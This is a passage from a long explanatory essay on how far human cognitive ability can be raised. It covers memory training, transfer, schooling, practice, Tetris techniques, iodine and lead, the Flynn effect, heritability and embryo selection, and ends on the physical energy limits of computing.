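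He had got round the limit on working memory by storing the digits in long-term memory and keeping only a few cues in mind at once. Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, similarly describe many kinds of expertise as skills that "circumvent basic limits" on working memory. Chase and Ericsson later proposed that working memory does expand with skill, because experts can reach relevant parts of long-term memory so quickly. They based this partly on an expert in mental calculation and a waiter who used memory techniques. This is compatible with their earlier conclusion, since the expansion applies only to material the expert knows well.

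S.F.'s improvement also did not require him to take in information at a higher rate than those discussed earlier. Training raised his span from seven random digits, which contain about 23 bits, to 79, which contain about 262. He heard the digits at one per second, or 3.3 bits per second, which is well below the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour.

According to the 1980 abstract, there is "seemingly no limit" to memory performance with the right system. Results from one student can't justify a claim that broad, but later evidence supports the idea that 79 digits was not a ceiling. In *Mnemonic training for the acquisition of skilled digit memory*, two young adults with average spans learned to recall 80 to 90 digits, although the experimenters chose digits that suited one trainee's knowledge of historical dates. Memory competitors have since recalled more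 than 500 digits heard at one per second. A person's digit span before training is therefore a very poor guide to the span they could reach.

### Training people towards their maximum

*Reserve capacity* is the gap between what a person does now and the best they can reach with support and training. Baltes and Lindenberger (1988), in *On the Range of Cognitive Plasticity in Old Age*, divide performance into three levels. The first is how well someone does on an ordinary test. The second is how well they could do today with better instructions, more time or more motivation, and the third is how well they could do after training. Doctors make a similar distinction when they put a patient on a treadmill, because a weak heart may look healthy at rest.

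Ordinary test scores can be well below the second level. In one experiment, 30 people with an average age of 69 took the same two reasoning tests eight times in about a month. Nobody taught them or told them how they had done, yet their average scores rose by slightly more than one standard deviation, with no sign of levelling off. In another experiment, older people given four times the usual time solved as many problems as people coached by experts, but made more mistakes on the hardest ones.

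In *Testing-the-limits and the study of adult age differences in cognitive plasticity*, Kliegl, Smith and Baltes (1989) taught the *method of loci* to adults aged 19 to 29 and 65 to 83 to find out how much further they could improve with training. A person using this method memorises a series of places, pictures each new word at the next place, and recalls the words in order by revisiting the places in imagination. The study used landmarks in Berlin, so a trainee given the word "rooster" might imagine a rooster impaled on the city's radio tower.

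People usually recall fewer than ten words in order from a long list. After two sessions of instruction, the young adults recalled an average of 23.6 words from a list of 30 when they had 15 or 20 seconds for each word, and the older adults recalled 13.3. A few hours of teaching were therefore enough to reveal substantial reserve capacity in both groups.

The researchers then made the task harder by presenting the words faster. Training increased the gap between the age groups until their scores barely overlapped. In *On the locus and process of magnification of age differences*, Kliegl, Smith and Baltes found that the gap widened early in training when people had plenty of time for each word, and later in training when they had only five seconds.

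In *Further Testing of Limits of Cognitive Plasticity*, Baltes and Kliegl (1992) tested whether the older adults only needed more practice. They gave 35 of the original 37 people another 18 sessions, for a total of 38 one-hour sessions over 16 months. By the end, each person had tried to link a word to a landmark 4,380 times. They also adjusted the training to each person, letting people return to a slower speed when they struggled.

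Even at the end of the programme, the older adults recalled an average of 14.3 words across speeds from 20 seconds to 3 seconds per word, fewer than the 17.0 the young adults had recalled soon after their first instruction. None of the older adults reached the young average, even though the older group had a higher average IQ (125 compared with 118). Neither group improved much in the second half of the training, and people kept nearly the same rank within their group.

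This looks quite like Galton's fixed maximum. It is harder to dismiss than an untrained typist's plateau because the researchers had taught people a good method, given them plenty of practice and gradually raised the difficulty. The gap also widened. If people differed only in how much they had practised, the same training should have made them more alike. Baltes and Kliegl think ageing of the brain is the most likely explanation.

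Baltes and Kliegl also warn that evidence about reserve capacity "is never final in an absolute sense". A different technique, or more than ten minutes to recall each list, might have produced better scores. The two groups grew up in different times, although they doubt that this could explain such a large difference. The study compared young and old people, so it does not establish that two healthy 25-year-olds have different maximums.

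Like S.F., older people can sometimes work around a limit on their abilities. Baltes and Lindenberger describe a study of expert typists in which the older ones reacted more slowly to individual letters than the younger ones but typed just as well, because they read further ahead in the text.

### Whether training one ability improves others

S.F.'s training did not improve his memory for letters. Psychologists use *near transfer* for improvement on similar tasks, such as remembering letters after practising with digits, and *far transfer* for improvement on quite different ones, such as solving unfamiliar puzzles. Far transfer matters more to the question of human potential, because a person who had to train each ability separately would soon run out of time.

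In 2008 Susanne Jaeggi and colleagues reported that young adults did better on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, after training on a task called the dual *n*-back. In this task, a person sees a series of squares while hearing a series of letters, and has to respond whenever the current square or letter matches the one a set number of steps earlier. The computer increased the number of steps as people improved.

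Other researchers struggled to repeat the result. In *Can we enhance working memory?*, Rodas, Asimakopoulou and Greene (2024) analysed studies of computerised training in healthy young and middle-aged adults. In 33 comparisons covering 2,729 people, training improved fluid intelligence by an average of 0.007 standard deviations, or about a tenth of an IQ point. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.6 points to a gain of about 1.8, so the data are consistent with a small benefit but not a large one.

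Some earlier reviews had found larger benefits, partly because many studies compared trainees with people who did nothing. Trainees who expect to improve may try harder on the final test. A better study gives the comparison group a dummy programme that takes as long and sounds as promising. Rodas and colleagues describe a review of 87 comparisons in which the gains were smaller when the comparison group had such a programme. Training improved scores on other tests of working memory, but not on tests of abilities less closely related to it.

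Reviews that combine many earlier reviews also fail to find *far transfer*. *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer*, an article about sport, summarises one such review and finds no support in psychology for the claim that working-memory training improves abilities such as reasoning and language. Similarly, Ericsson and colleagues note that experts have superb memory for material from their own field but ordinary memory for anything else.

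More than a century ago, Thorndike proposed that training on one task carries over to another only to the extent that the two share elements. In *The asymmetry of working memory training transfer*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out that this explanation is incomplete. Similarity is symmetric, yet some studies have found that training on one task helps with a second more than training on the second helps with the first. In one example, *n*-back training improved grammar processing more than grammar training improved working memory.

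Most programmes may be too short. Half of those that Fu and colleagues reviewed lasted about seven hours or less, while S.F. practised for more than 230 hours. But reviews disagree about whether longer training produces more transfer, and S.F.'s results suggest that a person can practise for a long time and improve at only one thing.

### Brain training and dementia twenty years later

The best evidence that brief training might have a lasting effect comes from older adults. ACTIVE, a US trial that began in 1998, randomly assigned 2,802 people aged 65 or over to training in memory, reasoning or speed, or to no training. Each type of training lasted up to ten sessions. In speed training, people searched for objects that appeared on a screen for shorter and shorter times, and the computer made the task harder as they improved. Some participants who completed at least eight sessions also received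 booster sessions about one and three years later.

Coe, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of cognitive training on claims-based diagnosed dementia over 20 years*, used medical insurance records to find out which participants were later diagnosed with dementia. They had suitable records for 2,021 people. Over 20 years, 48.7 per cent of the untrained group were diagnosed, compared with 43.6 per cent of the speed-training group. After adjustment for other differences, the speed-training group's rate was 13 per cent lower, which could easily be due to chance. The results for memory and reasoning training were similar.

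People who received speed training and were assigned to boosters had a 25 per cent lower rate of dementia diagnosis than the untrained group (confidence interval 5 to 41 per cent). Speed training without boosters made no difference. NIH's *Cognitive speed training over weeks may delay the diagnosis of dementia* (2026) emphasised the 25 per cent figure, but the statistician Baptiste Leurent called the evidence questionable in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study looking at cognitive training and dementia*.

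Leurent objected that this comparison was unfair. People had to complete at least eight sessions before they could receive boosters, so the booster group excluded people who had dropped out, perhaps because of poor health, while the untrained group included everybody. The researchers also made six such comparisons without correcting for the number. If training had no effect and the comparisons were independent, at least one would still look significant about a quarter of the time.

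The trial randomly chose which eligible people would receive boosters, so comparing those two groups is fairer. In the speed group, 39.8 per cent of those assigned to boosters were later diagnosed with dementia, compared with 45.8 per cent of eligible people who were not assigned to them. The adjusted rate was 19 per cent lower with boosters, and the confidence interval for that reduction just reaches zero. The result is promising but borderline significant. It needs another trial, ideally run by people with no financial interest in the outcome, since one of the researchers owns stock in the company that sells the speed training.

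The effect, if real, is on how long people keep their abilities. That would be a great benefit, but it would not mean that ten hours of training can raise a healthy young adult's maximum ability.

### What an extra year of school adds

School is the longest cognitive training that most people receive. A school year often includes around a thousand hours of teaching in many subjects, far more than any brain-training programme. People who stay in education longer score higher on intelligence tests, but this correlation alone doesn't show that schooling raises scores, because children who do well on tests are also more likely to stay in school.

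Researchers cannot randomly keep children out of school, so they use *quasi-experiments*, in which something other than ability has made otherwise similar people spend different amounts of time in school. In a 2018 meta-analysis, *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found gains in intelligence with all three of the study designs they examined.

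| Design | Who the researchers compare | IQ points per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | People with similar scores in childhood who later spent different amounts of time in education | About 1 |
| Change of policy | People affected and unaffected by a new minimum school-leaving age | About 2 |
| School-entry date | Children of almost the same age in different school years | About 5 |

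The first design is the weakest, because two children with equal scores at eleven may still differ in ambition or family support, and either could affect both their schooling and their later scores. Studying a change of policy avoids most of this problem. In the 1960s, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, and municipalities made the change at different times. Young men took an intelligence test when they were called up for military service, so researchers could compare the scores of men born in the same years who had to stay in school for different lengths of time.

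The school-entry design compares children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school. If a school admits children who turn five by 31 August, a child born on that day starts a year earlier than one born the next day. Researchers plot test scores against date of birth and look for a sudden jump at the cut-off. Age alone should change scores gradually, so the jump gives an estimate of what the extra year of school added. The estimate can be wrong if many parents delay their child's entry, but researchers can check for that.

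These designs may give different results partly because they measure different things. School-entry studies usually test children soon after the extra year, while the other two mostly test adults, and some of the early gain may have faded by then. Raising the school-leaving age also affects only teenagers who would otherwise have left. Nobody has established that each year of school adds as much as the one before, so an average gain of about 3.4 points a year does not mean that twelve years of school add 40 IQ points.

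It is also unclear what kind of improvement these points represent. In 2015 Ritchie and two colleagues studied about a thousand Scots who took an intelligence test at 11 and further tests at about 70. Extra education seemed to improve particular skills without raising general intelligence. If so, school works somewhat like S.F.'s training, except that the skills it teaches are useful on many tests and in much of adult life. Schooling may also have contributed to the rise in test scores across generations.

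A child's test score at age ten does not show the highest score they could ever reach, because scores depend partly on how much schooling a child has had, and a ten-year-old will usually have more.

### How much practice explains

In a 1993 study of why some people become experts, Ericsson and colleagues asked violin students at a Berlin academy to estimate how much they had practised throughout their lives. By the age of 18, the best students had practised alone for an average of about 7,400 hours, the good ones for about 5,300, and future music teachers for about 3,400. The researchers concluded that many characteristics people had attributed to talent were the result of at least ten years of intense practice.

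In 2014 Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies of practice and performance. Practice accounted for about a quarter of the differences between people in games such as chess, and slightly less in music and sport. It accounted for about 5 per cent in education and about 1 per cent in professions such as programming. They concluded that practice matters, but less than Ericsson had argued.

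Ericsson objected that many of these studies had measured group lessons, playing for fun or class attendance instead of deliberate practice. In 2019 he and Kyle Harwell reanalysed the studies that they thought met the original definition, and found that deliberate practice explained 29 per cent of the differences in performance. The figure rose to 61 per cent when they corrected for people's unreliable estimates of their own practice. That correction is reasonable in principle, but the result depends heavily on how unreliable one assumes the estimates to be.

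Also in 2019, Macnamara and Megha Maitra repeated the violin study with interviewers who did not know which group each violinist belonged to. The best violinists had practised no more than the good ones, though both groups had practised more than the least accomplished. Practice explained 26 per cent of the differences between the violinists, compared with 48 per cent in the original data. Practice seems to distinguish serious players from less serious ones better than the best from the very good.

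Chess players also vary greatly in how much practice they need to reach master level. In a study of Argentine players by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, one took about 3,000 hours and another more than 23,000. Others had practised even longer without becoming masters. Some of this variation may come from starting age or the quality of practice, but better coaching is unlikely to explain all of an eightfold difference.

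The percentages in this dispute measure how much of the difference in skill between people is explained by practice, so they depend on how much practice varies within the group. If ten pianists had each practised for exactly 5,000 hours, practice would explain none of the difference between them, yet none of them could have played a sonata without it. Macnamara and Hambrick's claim that practice leaves most differences between people unexplained is therefore compatible with Ericsson's claim that nearly everyone could improve enormously.

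Neither side's figures answer Galton's question, because comparing people who have practised for different lengths of time does not show whether any of them had permanently stopped improving. Researchers have to track a skill for many years to see whether an apparent maximum lasts.

### How Tetris players got past level 29

Competitive Tetris is a good example, because the game has hardly changed since 1989 and players record their results precisely. In the Nintendo Entertainment System version, the pieces fall faster as the player advances. At level 29 they fall from the top of an empty board to the bottom in about a third of a second. Holding down a direction button moves a piece sideways at ten columns per second, so it can travel only about three columns before it lands, but it may need to travel five to reach the edge of the board. Players called level 29 the "kill screen", and for about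 two decades most considered it the end of the game.

The calculation was correct, but it assumed that players would hold the button down. A player who taps the button fast enough can move a piece more than ten columns per second. Thor Aackerlund tensed his arm until his thumb vibrated on the button, a technique called *hypertapping*, and in 2011 he became the first person known to have reached level 30. Joseph Saelee used the same technique to win the 2018 world championship at 16.

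Hypertapping is tiring, and few people can do it quickly for long. Around 2020 Christopher Martinez developed *rolling*, in which a player keeps one thumb lightly on the button and drums the fingers of the other hand on the back of the controller. Each finger pushes the button against the thumb, so a single roll of the hand produces several presses. Good players can reach about 20 presses per second. The pieces do not speed up after level 29, so a player who can manage that level can in principle keep going. In December 2023 Willis Gibson, who was 13, reached level 157, where the game froze because its code could not handle the level. Only computer programs had got that far before.

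Players' hands had not changed since 1989. Players had mistaken the limit of one way of pressing a button for the limit of human ability. Holding the button down really did have a ceiling, so more practice at it would never have revealed the mistake. Discovering it took a new technique and a large online community in which thousands of players could watch and copy that technique. Professional Go players may have been in a similar position before they could learn from AlphaGo, the program that beat a world champion in 2016.

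The example is a limited guide to thinking because the main obstacle at level 29 was how fast players could move a piece. A new grip would not help someone who could not decide where to put it. Such stories are also more memorable than stories of plateaus that nobody overcame, so they may make breakthroughs seem more common than they are.

A plateau is better evidence of a ceiling when many people have tried hard to get past it using different methods, and when researchers can identify a cause that no change of method would remove. The plateau at level 29 did not meet the second condition, because it was caused by a slow way of using the controller. The limit of about four chunks in working memory is stronger evidence. Hundreds of hours of practice did not appear to raise it for S.F., and the woman who invented her own system also stopped at four groups. However, S.F. learned to remember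 79 digits despite this limit.

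## Population studies of test scores, deprivation and genes

Studies of large populations can measure how much people lose from harmful conditions, as well as the kind of gains that training studies measure. Iodine deficiency and lead poisoning are the clearest examples of such conditions, because both lower test scores, and governments know how to prevent them.

### Iodine and lead

The body needs iodine to make thyroid hormones, which a fetus needs for its brain to develop. In *Correction*, Bougma, Aboud and colleagues (2014) estimate that iodine deficiency lowers the IQ of children aged five and under by an average of 7.5 points.

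The researchers corrected a mistake in their own meta-analysis, *Iodine and Mental Development of Children 5 Years Old and Under*. In one trial, pregnant women received either a single dose of iodine or a placebo, and their children later averaged 115 and 103 respectively on a test. The researchers had misread how widely the scores varied, so a gap of about half a standard deviation looked like a whole one. With the error fixed, the four types of study they reviewed give losses of 6.9 to 8.1 points. Only two of the studies were randomised trials, and they give a loss of 7.2 points, close to the rest.

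An often-quoted older figure of 13.5 points is probably too high. Most of the studies behind it compared villages that had enough iodine with villages that did not, and these may also differ in wealth or schooling. *Benefits of Docosahexaenoic Acid, Folic Acid, Vitamin D and Iodine* describes a review of 37 Chinese studies with the same problem. Children in areas with enough iodine scored about 12 points higher than untreated children in deficient areas, but also 5 points higher than children who had received iodine since before birth.

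A loss of 7.5 points across a population whose scores follow a bell curve would nearly triple the share of people scoring below 70, from 2.3 to 6.7 per cent, and cut the share above 130 to about a quarter of what it was.

The effect of milder iodine deficiency is less certain. According to *Gestational and childhood urinary iodine concentrations and children's cognitive function*, British, Spanish and Dutch studies that followed mothers and children have given mixed results.

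Researchers cannot randomly assign children to lead exposure, so the evidence on its effects comes from following children who were exposed to different amounts. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005) combined seven such studies in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, covering 1,333 children from the United States, Mexico, Australia and Yugoslavia. They adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and how stimulating the home was. Children with 30 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood scored 6.9 IQ points lower than children with 2.4 (95 per cent confidence interval 4.2 to 9.4).

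The first few micrograms seem to do the most harm. The researchers' curve is approximately

IQ points lost = 2.7 × ln(higher lead level ÷ lower lead level)

so each doubling costs about 1.9 points. Going from 2.4 to 10 micrograms costs 3.9 points, while going from 20 to 30 costs only 1.1. The study found no safe level. Before 1970, American health authorities had treated anything under 60 micrograms as acceptable, and they lowered the limit in stages to 10 by 1991.

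Claire Ernhart (2006), who had worked on one of the original studies, objected in *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* that the team had focused on lead measured near the time of the IQ test because that measure had the strongest link with IQ. The link might partly reflect differences between families that the analysis had not fully removed. Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had agreed in advance to focus on the measure with the strongest link, and that Ernhart had originally been part of the agreement. All four of their lead measures gave similar results, and leaving out any one of the seven studies changed the estimate by no more than 13 per cent. Some of the 6.9 points may still be due to poverty, but it would be surprising if most of them were.

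The effect of these losses on potential depends on when the harm happens and whether it is permanent. Severe iodine deficiency before birth can do irreversible damage, so an affected child might reach her own ceiling and still fall well short of what she could have done if her mother had used iodised salt. Some milder harm is reversible. *The role of nutrition in children's neurocognitive development, from pregnancy through childhood* describes trials in Albania and New Zealand in which iodine supplements improved the reasoning of mildly deficient children aged 10 to 13.

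### Why test scores rose for a century

Publishers score an IQ test against a sample of people who took it when it was new, and they set that sample's average at 100. When they replace the sample, they reset the average to 100, which hides any change in the population. To find out whether people are improving, researchers must use an old test or one that has stayed the same.

In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn systematically compared IQ scores across generations and found that they were rising almost everywhere he looked. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* (Pietschnig and Voracek, 2015) combined results from almost four million people in 31 countries and estimated that this rise, the *Flynn effect*, averaged 2.8 points per decade from 1909 to 2013. Scores rose by 4.1 points per decade on tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems and by 2.1 on tests of knowledge such as vocabulary.

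Average scores rose by about 29 points between 1909 and 2013. Someone with an average score in 1909 would therefore score about 71 by 2013 standards, close to the usual threshold for intellectual disability. People in 1909 ran railways and published physics papers, so the tests cannot be a simple measure of ability.

Some of the rise probably reflects healthier brains and more schooling. Each extra year of school raises scores by a few points. Gains slowed sharply during the Second World War, and several studies have found larger gains among low scorers than high scorers, as one would expect if the worst-off children were getting better food and teaching. Lead levels fell in the United States as scores rose. But schooling cannot be the whole explanation, because scores also rose among children too young for school.

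People may also have become more used to tests. Doing pattern puzzles in magazines teaches people what to look for, and those who guess when stuck will score higher than those who leave a blank. Pietschnig and Voracek cite studies that allowed for changes in how people take tests and still found substantial gains.

A third explanation is that modern life trains particular skills. Oberleiter, Wurzer and colleagues, in *Generational IQ test score changes and the positive manifold of intelligence*, compare this to a decathlete who concentrates on the javelin. The athlete's total rises at first, then stalls as the javelin improves more slowly and the other events suffer. The stall reflects specialisation rather than a loss of athletic ability. But in their own sample of 204 Austrian air force pilots and air traffic controllers, they found rising scores and no sign that abilities were becoming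 more separate. The sample was small and highly selected, so this is weak evidence either way.

### Norwegian brothers and the reversal

Scores have since stopped rising or begun to fall in some places. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores*, a study of Danish conscripts, cites an analysis that found declines in 13 countries. Some researchers blamed genes, arguing that less able parents were having more children and that improvements in health and schooling had hidden the effect until they stopped.

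*Flynn effect and its reversal are both environmentally caused* (2018), by the Norwegian economists Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, tested this with the conscription test scores of nearly all Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991. *Reason* reports that the average score rose from 99.5 for men born in 1962 to 102.3 for those born in 1975, then fell to 99.4 for those born in 1989.

Bratsberg and Rogeberg compared brothers. Each child inherits a random selection of the same parents' genes, so a boy born in 1985 should not, on average, have worse genes than his brother born in 1980. If test scores fell because less able families had more children, the decline would appear between families but not between brothers.

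*Norwegian IQ scores are falling* (Bratsberg, 2019) reports that a simple comparison of brothers showed the same rise and fall in scores, although the fall was smaller than in the population. The researchers then looked at families whose first two children were boys and adjusted for several complications, including missing scores. More men had missing scores in the later years, and those men tended to have low-scoring brothers, so the true decline was steeper than the raw averages suggested. After these adjustments, the trends within and between families matched. The exact match depends on the adjustments being right, but the finding that scores rose and fell within families does not. The researchers also found that less able men were having fewer children than other men, which is the opposite of what the genetic explanation requires.

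| Explanation for the decline | Does comparing brothers rule it out? |
|---|---|
| Less able parents have more children | Yes, as the main cause |
| Immigration changed which families the army tests | Yes, as the main cause |
| Schools or daily habits changed | No, because brothers of different ages grow up in different years |
| The test suits recent generations less well | No, for the same reason |
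| Better food and health care have stopped adding points | No, but this would explain a flat line better than a fall |

The last explanation is that scores reached a ceiling. Oberleiter and colleagues note that scores fell first in some of the world's richest countries, where most children already had good food and medical care. That may well be why the gains stopped, but it can't be why scores then fell by three points. Men born in 1975 averaged 102.3, so men born in 1989, who averaged 99.4, were presumably below their limit.

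This assumes that the test measured the same thing throughout, which is doubtful. The Norwegian army has used almost the same test since 1954, with parts on patterns, synonyms and arithmetic. Nordmo, Norrøne and Lang-Ree (2025), in *Reevaluating the Flynn effect, and the reversal*, found that better pattern-solving produced most of the rise in scores, while worse vocabulary and arithmetic produced most of the fall. They attribute neither to a change in general ability. A young man may miss a question because the word has gone out of use, or because he has always done arithmetic on a phone.

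Wahlkrantz and Melin (2026), in *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, add that the army changed the arithmetic part to multiple choice in the 1990s, around the time arithmetic scores began to fall. The pattern test is also imprecise for high scorers and may be too easy to show further gains among them, which would be a ceiling in the test rather than in their ability. Wahlkrantz and Melin rightly point out that a flawed test doesn't rule out a real decline, but the flaws make the decline hard to interpret.

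Recent studies elsewhere have also found different skills moving in different directions. ScienceAlert's *Are Americans Actually Getting Dumber?* describes falling scores over 13 years among 394,378 Americans. SHARE-ERIC's *Europe's older adults are getting smarter each generation* reports on a 2026 study of more than 128,000 Europeans aged 50 and over, tested between 2005 and 2022. The number of animals people could name in a minute rose by the equivalent of 4 IQ points per decade, while basic numeracy rose by less than one point. Much of the gain disappeared once the researchers allowed for age and education. *Domain-specific patterns of the Flynn effect*, a meta-analysis covering 1909 to 2025, found trends ranging from a loss of 0.11 points a year to a gain of 0.30, depending on the skill. It also reports that tests often fail to measure the same thing in different generations.

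So the average person in 1909 scored far below the best that someone with the same genes could have scored on these tests. It is much less clear how far their thinking was from the best they could have done.

### Why heritability is not a ceiling

People often take the heritability of intelligence as a measure of how little anyone can change it. *Heritability* is the share of the differences between people, in a particular population, that goes with differences in their genes:

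heritability = genetic variance ÷ total variance

Deary, Cox and Hill (2021), in *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, put the heritability of intelligence at about 50 per cent across all ages, mainly from studies of twins and families. Estimates can be as low as 20 to 30 per cent for children and as high as 70 per cent for adults. Methods that compare the DNA of unrelated people usually give 20 to 30 per cent, partly because they miss rarer genetic variants.

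Both numbers in the formula measure how much people differ from one another, and neither includes the average. Suppose a country has a total variance of 225 (a standard deviation of 15) and half of it is genetic. If iodine disappeared from the soil and everyone lost 7.5 points, the differences between people would stay the same, so heritability would still be 50 per cent, although everyone would be scoring lower than they could have. Putting the iodine back would not change the figure either. Flynn made the same point about rising scores, according to Deary and colleagues.

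Heritability can also rise because life has become fairer. If all children had equally good homes and schools, or equally bad ones, the remaining differences would be mostly genetic and heritability would approach 100 per cent.

The *reaction range*, which is the range of outcomes that one set of genes can produce in different environments, is a better guide to what a person could do. In a 1958 experiment, the psychologists R. M. Cooper and John Zubek used rats from two lines, one bred to be good at mazes and the other bred to be bad at them. The lines differed greatly when the rats grew up in ordinary cages. Both did badly when raised in bare cages, and both did well when raised with ramps, tunnels and other objects to explore. Anyone who tested only the rats from ordinary cages would have thought the poor performers were near their limit.

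The genetic disorder phenylketonuria is a human example. Children who have it cannot break down a substance found in most protein. On a normal diet they usually develop a severe intellectual disability, but most children with the same genes develop close to normally if doctors put them on a special diet soon after birth.

Researchers can only observe a person's reaction range across environments that somebody has tried. They can show that a person's ceiling is higher than a given score by finding a better environment, but they can't show that no better environment exists. Most children in rich countries already get enough iodine and have little exposure to lead, so the next improvement for them may be smaller, or may come from something nobody has thought of.

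### Choosing between embryos

If genes influence where a person's reaction range lies, parents might be able to have children with higher ceilings by choosing among embryos. During in vitro fertilisation (IVF), a clinic often creates several embryos and transfers one. A laboratory can read each embryo's DNA and calculate a *polygenic score*, which adds up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants.

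Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom worked out how much this could raise intelligence in a paper that MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) announced and a journal published in 2014. The calculation has two parts:

expected gain = i × s

Here s is the standard deviation of predicted IQ among one couple's embryos, and i is how many standard deviations the best embryo is likely to be above the average one. With two embryos i is 0.56, with ten it is 1.54, and with a hundred it is 2.51, so each extra embryo adds less than the one before.

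The value of s depends on the accuracy of the score. About half of genetic variation occurs among full siblings, because each child receives a random half of each parent's genes. If a score accounts for a fraction v of the variation in IQ, then s is about 15 × √(v/2). Shulman and Bostrom assumed an s of 7.5 points, which requires a score that accounts for 50 per cent of the variation, roughly everything that twin studies attribute to genes. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* used a more cautious 33 per cent, the share that common variants seemed to explain, and got an upper limit of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. With the scores available in 2016, the gain would have been about 3 points.

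Scores have improved since then. A validation study of one score, now part of a commercial product, compared siblings and found an association of about 0.45 with general intelligence, after correcting for the unreliability of short tests. That gives an s of about 4.8 points (15 × 0.45 × √½).

| Embryos to choose from | Predicted gain with Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | Predicted gain with an association of 0.45 |
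|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 2.7 points |
| 5 | 8.7 points | 5.5 points |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 12.0 points |

All these gains are predictions. Researchers have observed that siblings with higher scores tend to do better on tests and stay longer in education, but nobody has yet shown that a group of children chosen in this way scores higher on tests than it otherwise would have. Most children from the services that opened in 2025 are still babies.

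The companies' figures may overstate what parents can expect to gain. CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* describes Nucleus Genomics, an American company that offers predictions of an embryo's height, eye colour and intelligence. According to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*, the company's model projects a 14.3-point difference among ten embryos. If that is the gap between the highest and the lowest, parents should expect to gain about half of it, because without the test they would get an average embryo, not the worst one. Half of 14.3 is about 7.2, almost exactly the figure in the table.

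Even with an average gain of seven points, the result for any one family would depend heavily on chance. With an association of 0.45, the higher-scoring of two embryos would become the more intelligent sibling only about 65 times in 100. Many couples have fewer than ten healthy embryos, and some transfers fail. The score also works less well for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people in the original data. Its effect was about a third smaller for African Americans, which would reduce the average gain from 7.3 points to less than 5.

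*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* stresses that polygenic scores need to be accurate within families. A score can look more accurate when researchers compare unrelated people, because their home environments differ along with their genes. A child whose parents read a lot may inherit variants associated with reading and also grow up surrounded by books. Embryos of the same couple would all grow up with the same books, so that part of the score's accuracy would not help in choosing between them.

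*What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) reports that professional bodies have called the companies' promises premature and reckless, and that scientists are divided. Porneso, who researches genetic models of complex traits, contrasts these promises with established prenatal tests, which reliably detect an extra chromosome or a single-gene mutation.

Other objections would apply even if the predictions were perfect. D'Agostino (2026), in *Optimized Offspring*, is concerned that some families are already buying a possible genetic advantage that others cannot afford. Fechtel, in *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, argues that companies such as Herasight press parents to make their children compete from the beginning of life. An advantage in competing for places at selective universities disappears if all parents buy the same one, whereas a cure for a disease helps a child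 just as much when everyone else has it too.

In *A not so new eugenics*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow criticises the idea that parents should choose whichever child would lead to the best consequences. He says the case for enhancement follows easily from this idea. Sparrow sees this as a reason to be wary, because it brings the idea's supporters closer to the old eugenics than they admit.

Sparrow also notes that choosing between embryos means choosing which people will exist. A couple who pick one embryo over another therefore haven't raised any individual's potential. Selection could still raise a population's average ceiling over time, particularly if scientists learned to make eggs and sperm from stem cells and could select over many generations in a laboratory. Shulman and Bostrom thought selection of this kind could lead to very large changes. For now, the predicted gain from choosing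 the best of ten embryos is about the same size as the loss that iodised salt already prevents.

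## Physical, mathematical and engineering limits on machines

The owner of a computer can add memory in an afternoon, while parents who choose between embryos wait years to find out whether they gained anything. But a machine of any size needs energy, gives off heat, learns from a finite supply of examples and takes time to send signals between its parts. Some problems would also take any computer too long to solve. These limits matter to the comparison with people only if they are close to the limits of a brain.

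### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer can use to erase information. A memory cell may hold a 0 or a 1 before erasure, but afterwards it holds a 0 in either case. Two possible states have become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not let the total disorder of the cell and its surroundings fall, so the surroundings must take up some heat. The minimum for each bit is

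energy = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to 2.97 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain running on 20 watts could therefore erase at most

20 ÷ (2.97 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 6.7 × 10²¹ bits per second

or about 67 million per second for each of its roughly 10¹⁴ synapses. Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, gives a limit more than twice as high because he uses too small a value for the cost of an erasure.

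Nobody knows how many bits a brain erases. In one simple model of neurons, each spike erases about one bit. If 100 billion neurons each fire once a second, they erase 10¹¹ bits per second, which would take only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ watts at Landauer's bound. Sandberg calls this a very weak bound on what a brain-like machine would need. The physicist David Wolpert thinks neurons are inefficient. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he points out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon.

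Sandberg was answering the physicist Lawrence Krauss, who had argued that a computer with the capacity of a human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, close to humanity's total power consumption. Such figures depend almost entirely on how many operations per second one assumes the brain performs. Krauss's figure implies about 4 × 10²⁰, while the median of several published estimates is 10¹⁸. Sandberg also doubts that a machine has to copy the brain's operations at all. A person needs about an hour to sort a thousand items, but a computer needs only microseconds because it does not have to route each comparison through billions of neurons.

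Landauer's bound applies only to machines that keep reusing their memory, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) explains. A machine supplied with blank memory can copy information into it without erasing anything. In principle this can release almost no heat, provided the copying is extremely slow. But blanking the memory beforehand releases the heat that the copying avoids.

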